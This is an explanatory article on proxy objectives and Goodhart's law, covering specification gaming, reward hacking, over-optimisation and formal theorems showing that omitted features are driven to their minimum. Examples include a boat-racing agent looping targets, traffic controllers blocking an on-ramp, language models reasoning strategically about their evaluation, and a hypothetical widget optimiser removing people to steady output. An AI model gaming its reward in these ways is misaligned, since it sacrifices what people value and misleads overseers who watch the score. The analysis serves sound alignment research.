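# Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law: how optimisers exploit what a utility function leaves out

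## What a proxy objective is, and what it leaves out

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools try to raise test scores when the aim is education, and governments try to raise GDP when the aim is welfare. Such substitutes are useful and often unavoidable, but past some point, further gains in the measured quantity tend to harm the thing it stood for. Economists, management scholars and AI researchers have all run into this problem. It matters most to AI researchers because much of their work is finding better ways to increase a given number.

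In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes what happens when a university department that wants good research maximises its publication count. At first the count and the quality of the research rise together. But staff time is limited, and after a while the easiest way to add a paper is to take effort away from things the count does not measure, such as originality. The department publishes many variations on one paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

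Most of the subject's terms apply to this case. *True utility* is how good a state of the world is, judged by everything the people concerned care about. The *proxy* is the function that somebody actually maximises, here the publication count. Originality is an *unmentioned feature* because it matters to true utility but does not appear in the proxy. A *gap* is any reachable set of states or actions that the proxy scores higher than true utility warrants, such as the near-duplicate papers. The *optimiser* is whatever process selects for a high proxy score, such as a head of department, a search algorithm or a neural network's training run.

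*Optimisation power* is how far the optimiser shifts outcomes from a baseline towards high proxy scores. Researchers often measure it by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term a little differently, for the range of policies (rules for choosing actions) that an agent can effectively search, given its model size, its training time and how finely it can observe and act. The two can differ, because a large model that stops training early has a wide range of policies available but has moved only a short way from the baseline.

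In symbols, a state of the world is a list of *n* features. True utility *u* depends on all *n*, while a proxy *û* like the department's depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*. Nobody has to be able to write *u* down, and it is not unique, since rescaling it or adding a constant changes no ranking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward, which therefore makes sense only when both are on a common scale. A proxy does harm by changing the order of the options, so one that overrates every option by ten points does none. Wang and colleagues accordingly call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order that the true objective gives.

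### Four ways for a proxy to be wrong

A proxy can omit a feature, as publication count omits originality. Neth calls this a subset proxy and thinks it is the natural case to study, since people usually use proxies because some features are hard to measure.

A proxy can also contain the right features with the wrong weights. In a traffic example from Pan and colleagues, the goal combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which keeps carbon emissions down. A proxy that underweights acceleration penalises emissions too little.

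Or the proxy may track something that merely correlates with the goal, as average vehicle speed correlates with short commutes.

A proxy can be accurate in all but rare states. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention wind gauges, which may read too low when the wind is stronger than the gauge can tolerate.

These kinds overlap, as average speed shows. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers pick a proxy because it fits the behaviour they have in mind, such as ordinary human driving. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the states and actions of some "base policy". This definition puts no limit on the error in states that the base policy rarely or never visits. Pan and colleagues found such a state in simulation, where their larger controllers, trained to maximise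 average speed, stopped cars on an on-ramp from merging. The cars on the main road, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp stayed stuck and the average commute got longer. No amount of data on normal traffic would have exposed the fault, because human drivers do not normally stay stopped on the ramp.

Pan and colleagues describe another category, errors of scope, in which the proxy covers only part of the domain. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. This is also an omission, because the proxy leaves out the local streets.

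### Gaps as an attack surface

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could try to get in. The gaps in an objective form a similar surface. The designer has to worry about all of them, one may be enough to spoil the result, and a gap exists even if no optimiser has found it yet. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes this last point about agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from a reward. If the reward is slightly wrong, a poor algorithm may land close to the intended solution because it cannot find anything cleverer, while a very good one finds an intricate and quite different solution. So an unchanged reward function that gave no trouble for years can start to give trouble after the algorithm is upgraded.

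A break-in requires someone who wants to get in, but an optimiser can exploit a gap in a proxy objective without intending to. If both functions are on the same scale, we can write the proxy as true utility plus an error, *û* = *u* + *e*. A state can score well because *u* is high or because *e* is high, and maximising the sum does not distinguish between them. Wherever error is easier to increase than true utility, the search will tend to increase error. Plain maximisation therefore performs the same search an attacker would. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from the theoretical and experimental literature that the divergence widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent.

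Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to show that whether behaviour is good or bad depends little on the search itself. The Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished human experts in the match against Lee Sedol, was an unexpected way to get a high score. So was the behaviour of a boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same targets again and again. Someone testing an algorithm could count both as successes, since they differ only in whether the objective was specified correctly.

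Some defences that work against burglars do not work against an optimiser that exploits a gap without ill will. There is no one to deter and no intruder to lock out, because the process that exploits the gap is the one doing the assigned work. The situation is milder in one respect, since an attacker may look for damage, whereas a maximiser takes whatever raises the score, and exploiting some gaps harms nothing that anybody values. The basic argument does not depend on ill will, but its absence is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues stress that large language models can reason about their own evaluation, and a system that does so strategically starts to resemble a real attacker.

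### Where the idea comes from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described the problem in close to its present form. He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns warfare from a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and so might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later retellings sometimes drop his condition that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete. An owner who visited the warehouse every week would still have a bad proxy, but could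 stop production while the losses were small.

The management scholar Steven Kerr found the same pattern in organisations. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that measured the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained and overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also cites universities, which reward publications while hoping for good teaching. The causes he gives include managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and the fact that some parts of a job are easier to see than others.

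Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, disputed that this was folly. They argued that organisations often serve two contradictory goals at once and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. The objection is fair, and it applies beyond management. A mismatch between a reward and an official aim proves a proxy error only if the official aim is what people really want. Kerr acknowledged that some rewarders get exactly the behaviour they privately desire, and that some employees do their jobs well regardless of what the system rewards. An optimiser that works from the proxy alone would not make up for a bad measure as those employees do.

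The name most people now use, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to target the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a pattern found in past data is liable to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",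 is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

Some later evidence pointed the same way. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a comparison across developed economies in which each country's targeted aggregate behaved differently from its untargeted ones. But the original observation has several possible explanations. If a bank picks the aggregate with the best record, part of that record is probably luck, and the aggregate will do worse later even if nobody changes their behaviour. People may also react to the policy, which was Goodhart's main explanation. He added that authorities with a target may adjust their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by others, so that they can claim success.

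Manheim and Garrabrant separate such mechanisms into four variants of Goodhart's law:

- *Regressional*: selection on an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it, so the states with the best scores are on average less good than they look.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the system into unusual states, where the relationship that people observed in ordinary states no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, as a teacher does by simply changing the grades.
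- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the measure, as in the story (possibly a legend) of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

These variants describe the effects of optimising a proxy, whereas the four kinds of proxy error describe the proxy before anyone optimises it. The variants also differ in how much damage to expect. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in their simple model, with normally distributed noise, stricter selection still improves the goal on average, though by less than the increase in scores. True utility usually falls only if something else goes wrong as well.

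### Specification gaming, reward hacking and over-optimisation

The AI literature has several terms for the resulting failures and uses them inconsistently. Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. People do this too, as when a student copies homework. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming of a reward or score that people use to train or test an AI system. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true utility falls. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this pattern, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2023, as true performance peaking and then degrading while the proxy score keeps rising. A language model can reach this stage gradually, as its answers grow longer and more flattering, without any single identifiable trick.

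Wang and colleagues list all three as synonyms or close relatives, together with *goal misgeneralisation*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that goal misgeneralisation occurs when deployed agents pursue goals at odds with those the training objective encoded. It is better treated separately, because it can happen even when the objective is flawless.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ on where it begins. Skalse and colleagues, in 2022, called a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. This is a property of the two reward functions, so it doesn't depend on whether an optimiser has run. Laidlaw and colleagues set a stricter test with two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and the optimised policy must end up worse than the base policy by the true reward.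 Without the first condition, the exact negative of the true reward would count as a "hacked" proxy, though it was never a proxy for anything. The second gives a clear threshold, but it excludes a system that games its score and still does slightly better than the baseline, which would count as reward hacking in the broader sense of the term.

### Russell's remark about omitted variables

Wiener's factory and the publishing department both sacrifice something that the objective left out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observed that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell was worried about machines that make very good decisions in the service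 of an imperfect utility function, not about machines that are conscious or evil. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he traced the difficulty to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a system optimises a fixed, known objective that people can seldom specify completely and correctly.

The word "often" matters here. A theorem shows that, given limited resources and some further assumptions, optimisation drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Without those assumptions, the remark is less obvious than it sounds. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that the remark is plausible when the objective calls for an extreme amount of something. A system that must make as many widgets as possible can use every resource in reach, but one that must make exactly 15, an ordinary number, seems to have no reason to disturb anything else.

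The essay then shows why the modest target may not be enough. Let *v* be the number of widgets and let the utility be −(*v* − 15)², which is highest at 15. In a world with random disturbances, the expected utility of a policy is

−Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)².

Ordinary competent work brings the average to 15 and the second term to zero. The first term remains, and it rewards any reduction in how much output varies, so an optimiser with this moderate target still has reason to pursue extreme steadiness. It can do so by building spare capacity, controlling suppliers or, in the extreme case, removing people who might interrupt production.

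How far an optimiser would go to make production steady depends on details the formula doesn't specify. If production varies by about one widget, removing that variation gains only one unit of utility. If the objective counted any downside of seizing a supply chain, that downside would easily outweigh the gain. If it counted none, an ideal maximiser would seize the supply chain for that one unit, though a weaker optimiser might never find the plan.

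## Why a feature left out of the objective gets driven to its minimum

Russell's remark that optimisers "often" push omitted variables to extreme values leaves open when this happens and how much harm it does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) answers both questions exactly for a simple model in which everything people care about draws on the same limited resources. If the proxy gives no credit for a feature, an optimiser can raise its score by reducing that feature and using the freed resources for features the proxy rewards.

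### The model

True utility *u* depends on all the features of a state, and the proxy *û* depends on only some of them. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write *L* and *J* for what Neth calls *n* and *k*.) Both functions are continuous and increase with every feature they depend on, so people want more of every feature.

A cost function *c* also rises with every feature, and only states with *c* ≤ 0 are feasible. The cost stands for scarce resources such as money, time or attention. Each feature has a lower bound, the worst value it can take. For the diversity of a video feed, that might be a single clip on repeat.

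The optimiser starts from an initial state and changes it gradually, staying within the feasible set, until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the optimiser, so their results apply to any search method that does this. Because the model is this general, it does not determine which route the optimiser takes or how quickly it moves.

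The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected value. The results then still hold, but true utility can no longer depend on how the features vary together.

### The proof that omitted features fall to their lower bounds

Theorem 1 states that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there.

Suppose the optimiser has reached a state that maximises the proxy, but some unmentioned feature, such as diversity, is still above its lower bound. Reducing diversity slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on diversity. It also lowers the cost, because cost increases with every feature. Since cost changes continuously, this leaves enough room under the constraint for at least a small increase in a mentioned feature, such as ad revenue. The new state is feasible and has a higher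 proxy score, so the original state cannot have maximised the proxy.

In his Alignment Newsletter comment on the paper, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes this as extraction, in which the system takes any resources that were supporting the forgotten feature and uses them elsewhere.

The proof does not refer to true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers some proxies that merely correlate with the goal. Suppose people care only about *x* and the designer uses *y* as a proxy because the two have risen and fallen together in the past. If both draw on the same resources, maximising *y* still drives *x* to its minimum. The past correlation does not prevent this, because it comes from a time when nobody was optimising hard for *y*.

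Theorem 1 does not by itself establish any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may still be optimal.

The proof is so short that its assumptions are easy to overlook. One is that every feature left out of the objective uses resources that could otherwise serve it. If a video platform could have more diversity without losing revenue, cutting diversity would free nothing, and a revenue maximiser would have no reason to cut it. The model also excludes features that help to sustain one another. A platform that makes its users miserable may lose them, and the revenue with them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, mention research suggesting that the pursuit of clicks can damage long-term engagement with a social network. An optimiser that looked far enough ahead would then protect users' well-being, but only as far as doing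 so increased revenue.

Finally, Theorem 1 requires the proxy to keep rising as its features rise, so it does not apply to the machine that must make exactly 15 widgets.

### A recommender system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

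Suppose every lower bound is zero and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with the features in the order just given. This resembles a chronological feed, with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. The squares add up to 80, so some resources are idle. One possible route is to put the idle resources into the two mentioned features, then take equal amounts from diversity and well-being.

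| State (revenue, quality, diversity, well-being) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to (5, 5, 5, 5), true utility rises with the proxy. It climbs from 16 to 20, the highest value of any feasible state. After that, over-optimisation sets in. True utility falls while the proxy keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy would see no sign of the decline. At (7, 7, 1, 1) true utility is back to 16, and the proxy is 0.14 points below its maximum. Gaining those last 0.14 points lowers true utility by nearly 1.9 more.

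The optimiser could instead cut diversity to zero at the outset for a tiny gain in revenue, and true utility would then fall immediately. But every route ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Putting a different pair of features in the proxy would still end with a true utility of 14.1, because all four features enter the utility and the constraint in the same way.

### Why diminishing returns make the trade go bad

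Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of feature *i* is

(∂*u*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*c*/∂*s*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the feature's current value. It measures how much true utility people gain for each unit of resource they spend on that feature.

In the recommender, one more point of any feature adds one point of utility and uses 2*s*ᵢ units of resource at the margin, so the sensitivity, or utility gained per unit of resource, is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 1/4 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity. A small amount of resource therefore adds three times as much utility in revenue, and moving it there from diversity is an improvement. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all the sensitivities equal 1/10 and no transfer helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the sensitivity is 1/14 for revenue and 1/2 for diversity, so each further transfer to revenue destroys seven times as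 much value as it creates.

Anyone maximising true utility would stop trading diversity for revenue when the sensitivities became equal. Diversity adds nothing to the proxy, so a proxy maximiser keeps making that trade as long as more revenue raises its score at all.

Returns can diminish because people value each extra unit of a feature less when they already have a lot of it, or because each extra unit takes more resources than the last. Only the second reason applies to the recommender, because its tenth point of revenue is worth as much as its first.

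Neth gives an example without diminishing returns. There are two features, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the lower bounds are zero, and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. A unit of resource always adds twice as much utility when it goes to *y* as when it goes to *x*. An optimiser with *y* as its proxy drives *x* to its minimum, as Theorem 1 requires, and ends at (0, 5), which is also the state with the highest true utility. But this depends on the designer having picked the right feature. With *x* as the proxy, the optimiser would end at (5, 0), where true utility is 5 instead of 10.

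### When the loss has no limit

The recommender ends up only about two points worse off than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns losses of any size and depends on a mathematical condition called compactness.

For any level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and satisfy the constraint *c* ≤ 0 must be compact, ignoring the lower bounds for now. Compact here means closed and bounded, so the set includes its own edge and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Informally, moving the world too far in any direction must produce a state that either violates the constraint or is worse than the chosen level.

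Theorem 2 states that if the compactness condition holds, fully optimising any proxy that omits a feature brings true utility down to any given level or lower, provided the lower bound of at least one omitted feature is low enough. Conversely, if every incomplete proxy can reduce true utility in this way, the compactness condition must hold.

The main part of the proof reuses the move from Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if it is at or above the chosen level. Because the set of acceptable, feasible states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state the optimiser can still shift a little more from an unmentioned feature to a mentioned one, provided the unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. This raises the proxy score, so the new state cannot be acceptable. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the acceptable set, and an optimiser that keeps approaching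 the maximum has to leave that set.

Another of Neth's examples shows the role of the lower bound. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each extra unit of *x* uses twice as much of the 20 as the one before. If *y* cannot go below 0, the optimiser ends near (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. If *y* can fall to −10, the optimiser ends near (4.32, −10), with a true utility of about −5.7, having given up ten units of *y* for 0.07 units of *x*. Lowering the bound further would reduce true utility without limit, although *x* would always stay below 4.33.

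The recommender does not behave like this. Its cost is a sum of squares, which rises with every feature only while the features are positive. The model requires a cost that always rises with every feature, so strictly speaking the recommender does not meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as doing so. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so a proxy maximiser would stop at zero and true utility would never end below 14.1.

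Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a set of assumptions that together guarantee compactness. The main one is diminishing returns, meaning that each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows and eventually shrinks towards zero. Utility and cost must also each be a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and every extra unit of a feature must cost at least some fixed amount. Requiring separate terms is demanding because it implies, for example, that the value of better engagement does not depend on how diverse the content is. These assumptions are not necessary for compactness, however. Neth's exponential example violates the minimum cost, since a unit of *x* costs almost nothing when *x* is very negative, yet it satisfies the compactness condition.

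### Two objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why maximising a proxy makes things worse.

Compactness is too weak a condition to show whether a particular proxy will do damage, because a high lower bound can prevent the harm. In the exponential example with both lower bounds at zero, maximising *x* from (3, 3) reduces true utility from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from (2, 2) leads to the same final state, but true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases. Theorem 2 describes what happens when the lower bound is low enough, and zero is not low enough for a start at (2, 2). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do name low lower bounds as one of their two key criteria.

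The improvement from (2, 2) can still hide a good deal of over-optimisation. The optimiser could first raise *x* to 4 while *y* stays at 2, which uses up all the resources and brings true utility to 6. Any further increase in *x* then requires reducing *y*, and true utility falls to 4.25. Anyone comparing only the start and the end would see a modest success, although the project has kept only about an eighth of the gain it had made at (4, 2).

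Compactness is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a floor. If true utility can never fall below some level, every feasible state is at or above that level, and the set of feasible states is not compact because it extends downwards without end. Neth shows that this has little to do with proxies by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states as before, so the best state is still near (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy maximiser still ends up in the corner, but compactness now fails. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer bounded utility functions, since unbounded ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

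In defence of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a theorem about unlimited loss could hardly apply to a utility function with a lower bound. The objection matters more for ordinary cases, such as a department whose research gets worse or a feed that its users come to dislike. Those losses are finite, and it should be possible to explain them without assuming that things could get infinitely bad.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

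Neth proposes two replacements, both of which build on Theorem 1.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one feature that the proxy omits above its lower bound. A proxy maximiser that settles on a final state leaves all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it never ends in the best state. Neth supports the condition's plausibility by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a fair settlement would presumably give something to at least one of the others. In the exponential example, the condition holds whatever the starting point, because *x* and *y* are equal in the best state. It fails in the example where true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*.

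An outcome can fall short of the best state and still be better than the status quo, as the start at (2, 2) illustrates. *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition that compares the outcome with the status quo. It holds if some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the proxy leaves utility lower than it was at the start. The best feasible state with *y* = 0 has a utility of 4.25, so the condition holds from (3, 3), where utility starts at 6, but fails from (2, 2), where it starts at 4.

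For the university department, Actual Balance would mean that its papers now have some significance, and that no number of wholly insignificant papers would make its research as good as it is today. Neth argues more generally that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. He connects this to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to take down a fence until one knows why somebody put it up.

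Both conditions avoid the problems with compactness. They refer to feasible states, so they account for the lower bounds. They also require less of the utility function. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states compare with one another, so squeezing utility into the range from 0 to 1 affects neither.

But Actual Balance is more demanding than it needs to be, as the recommender shows. The initial state (2, 2, 6, 6) has a true utility of 16. A feasible state with either diversity or well-being at zero and the other three features at about 5.77 has a true utility of 17.3. So Actual Balance fails, yet maximising the proxy still lowers true utility to 14.1. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy drives *all* the unmentioned features to their lower bounds at once, so it ends in a loss if the initial state is better than every feasible state in which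 all of them are at their lower bounds. This weaker condition is the same as Actual Balance when there is one unmentioned feature, but much easier to satisfy when there are hundreds, since a society might manage well after losing any one of a hundred things it values and still be ruined by losing all of them.

Whether either version holds in a real case depends on how bad the omitted features could get. The condition is plausible if users' well-being could fall a long way. But a feature already near its lower bound, such as originality in a department whose papers were never original, can't get much worse.

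### How much the proxy costs, and when

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum.

| Example | Start | Best feasible | End | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential constraint, from (3, 3) | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
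| Exponential constraint, from (2, 2) | 4 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| Recommender, from (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | 20 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 1.86 |

Ideal loss is the most utility worth giving up to find and maximise true utility instead of the proxy. In the exponential example, people should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 points of utility for better measurement. Actual loss is negative when maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing. Ideal loss is always at least as large as actual loss, because the starting state is itself feasible. Calculating either loss requires knowing true utility, so in practice people would have to estimate both.

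All of these results describe the state that the optimiser approaches in the long run. They don't establish how much optimisation it takes to get there or when the harm begins. On the route in the recommender table, true utility is still 18.4 when the proxy has made nine tenths of its total gain, and it drops below its starting value only in the last 1.4%. An optimiser that ran out of time or ability before then would have done more good than harm. On a different route, the harm could come first. Neth acknowledges this gap and says that closing it would take more specific assumptions about how the optimiser moves. He also thinks it would be foolish to count on proxy failure arriving too late to matter.

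The theorems also assume that the optimiser pursues one fixed proxy without human intervention. In the same model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under further assumptions, holding the unmentioned features constant or replacing the proxy at regular intervals can produce real gains. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which even a proxy that depends on every feature can be catastrophic.

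### The same problem in employment contracts

Economists had already derived something close to Theorem 1 for human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a building contractor who divides limited attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as care over detail, which the homeowner cannot. The job is worthless if the contractor neglects the unmeasured qualities entirely. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor do exactly that, so the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. Critics of paying teachers by test scores had made a similar argument about curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage would not work for a pure maximiser, which has no reason to do anything useful if its score is constant. It works for the contractor only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do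 a certain amount of work without extra pay and will divide it as the employer prefers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a reward function as an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every situation. People leave gaps in both for similar reasons: they cannot foresee everything, and some things are too expensive or too difficult to specify. Human contracts work despite the gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker paid by the box will walk around a vase in the way even if the contract does not mention vases, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply economists' advice to weaken incentives on what is easy to measure. A self-driving car may need a smaller reward for speed than its designers could give it, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving still has some effect.

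Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model to AI agents, but assume that the agent puts weight λ on the evaluation and 1 − λ on the true goal, rather than responding to the proxy alone. A dimension of quality that the evaluation doesn't measure then keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight, so it generally gets less effort than it should. But as long as λ is below 1 and the first bit of effort on each dimension is productive enough, the agent still puts some effort into every dimension.

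## How accurate a proxy must be to be safe to maximise

Maximising a proxy is nearly as good as maximising true utility if the proxy is close to true utility in every state. If it is close only on average, or in most of the states that somebody has checked, maximising it can lead to the worst state.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

The strictest requirement would be that the proxy never ranks two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *unhackable* if they meet this requirement and *hackable* if they don't. Increasing an unhackable proxy can never reduce the true reward, but the proxy may score two policies equally when one is better.

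"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Wrong weights make a proxy hackable only in some cases. If the attic is really worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives one point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5 points) above the kitchen.

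The harmless proxies are harmless only because the robot has eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days earns 0.5 under both the two-room proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward. The proxy is now hackable because it ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies identically, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same reward.

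The proof uses a policy's *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits usually counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift its visit counts in any direction that the environment allows, and each reward function has one direction in which its total rises fastest. If those directions differ for two reward functions, some small change raises one total and lowers the other. For example, if one total rises fastest to the north on a map and the other to the north-east, a step to the west-north-west raises the first and lowers the second. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this idea in a more general proof.

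The result still holds if the set contains only policies within some fixed margin of the best, or only almost deterministic policies, because small changes to the policy in every direction remain possible.

With a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find one, start with the true reward and gradually change it into a function that reverses some comparison between two policies. The comparison must pass through a tie before it reverses. The function at the first such tie is an unhackable proxy, because no comparison has yet reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so every proxy is equivalent to the true reward, exactly opposite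 to it or trivial.

This leaves a designer few options. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of these rankings. In each of the 12, a proxy can tie only one particular pair of policies without tying all four. The construction also starts from the true reward, which the designer of a proxy does not have.

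Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through, but they concede that it may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true order of even two policies, however small the difference between them. One of the two could be a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective, even if training is unlikely to reach it, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. Their theorem shows that every useful proxy misranks some policies, but it doesn't measure how much true reward is lost by maximising one.

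### Small errors everywhere

Suppose that the proxy *û* differs from true utility *u* by at most α in every state. Let *x* be the state with the highest true utility and *y* the state with the highest proxy score. Then

*u*(*y*) ≥ *û*(*y*) − α ≥ *û*(*x*) − α ≥ *u*(*x*) − 2α.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because *y* has the highest proxy score. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2α of true utility, however powerful the optimiser is. The proxy may be hackable, but the loss is negligible if α is small enough.

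*STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions in reinforcement learning that give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. This regret is the most true reward an agent could lose by relying on the proxy. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

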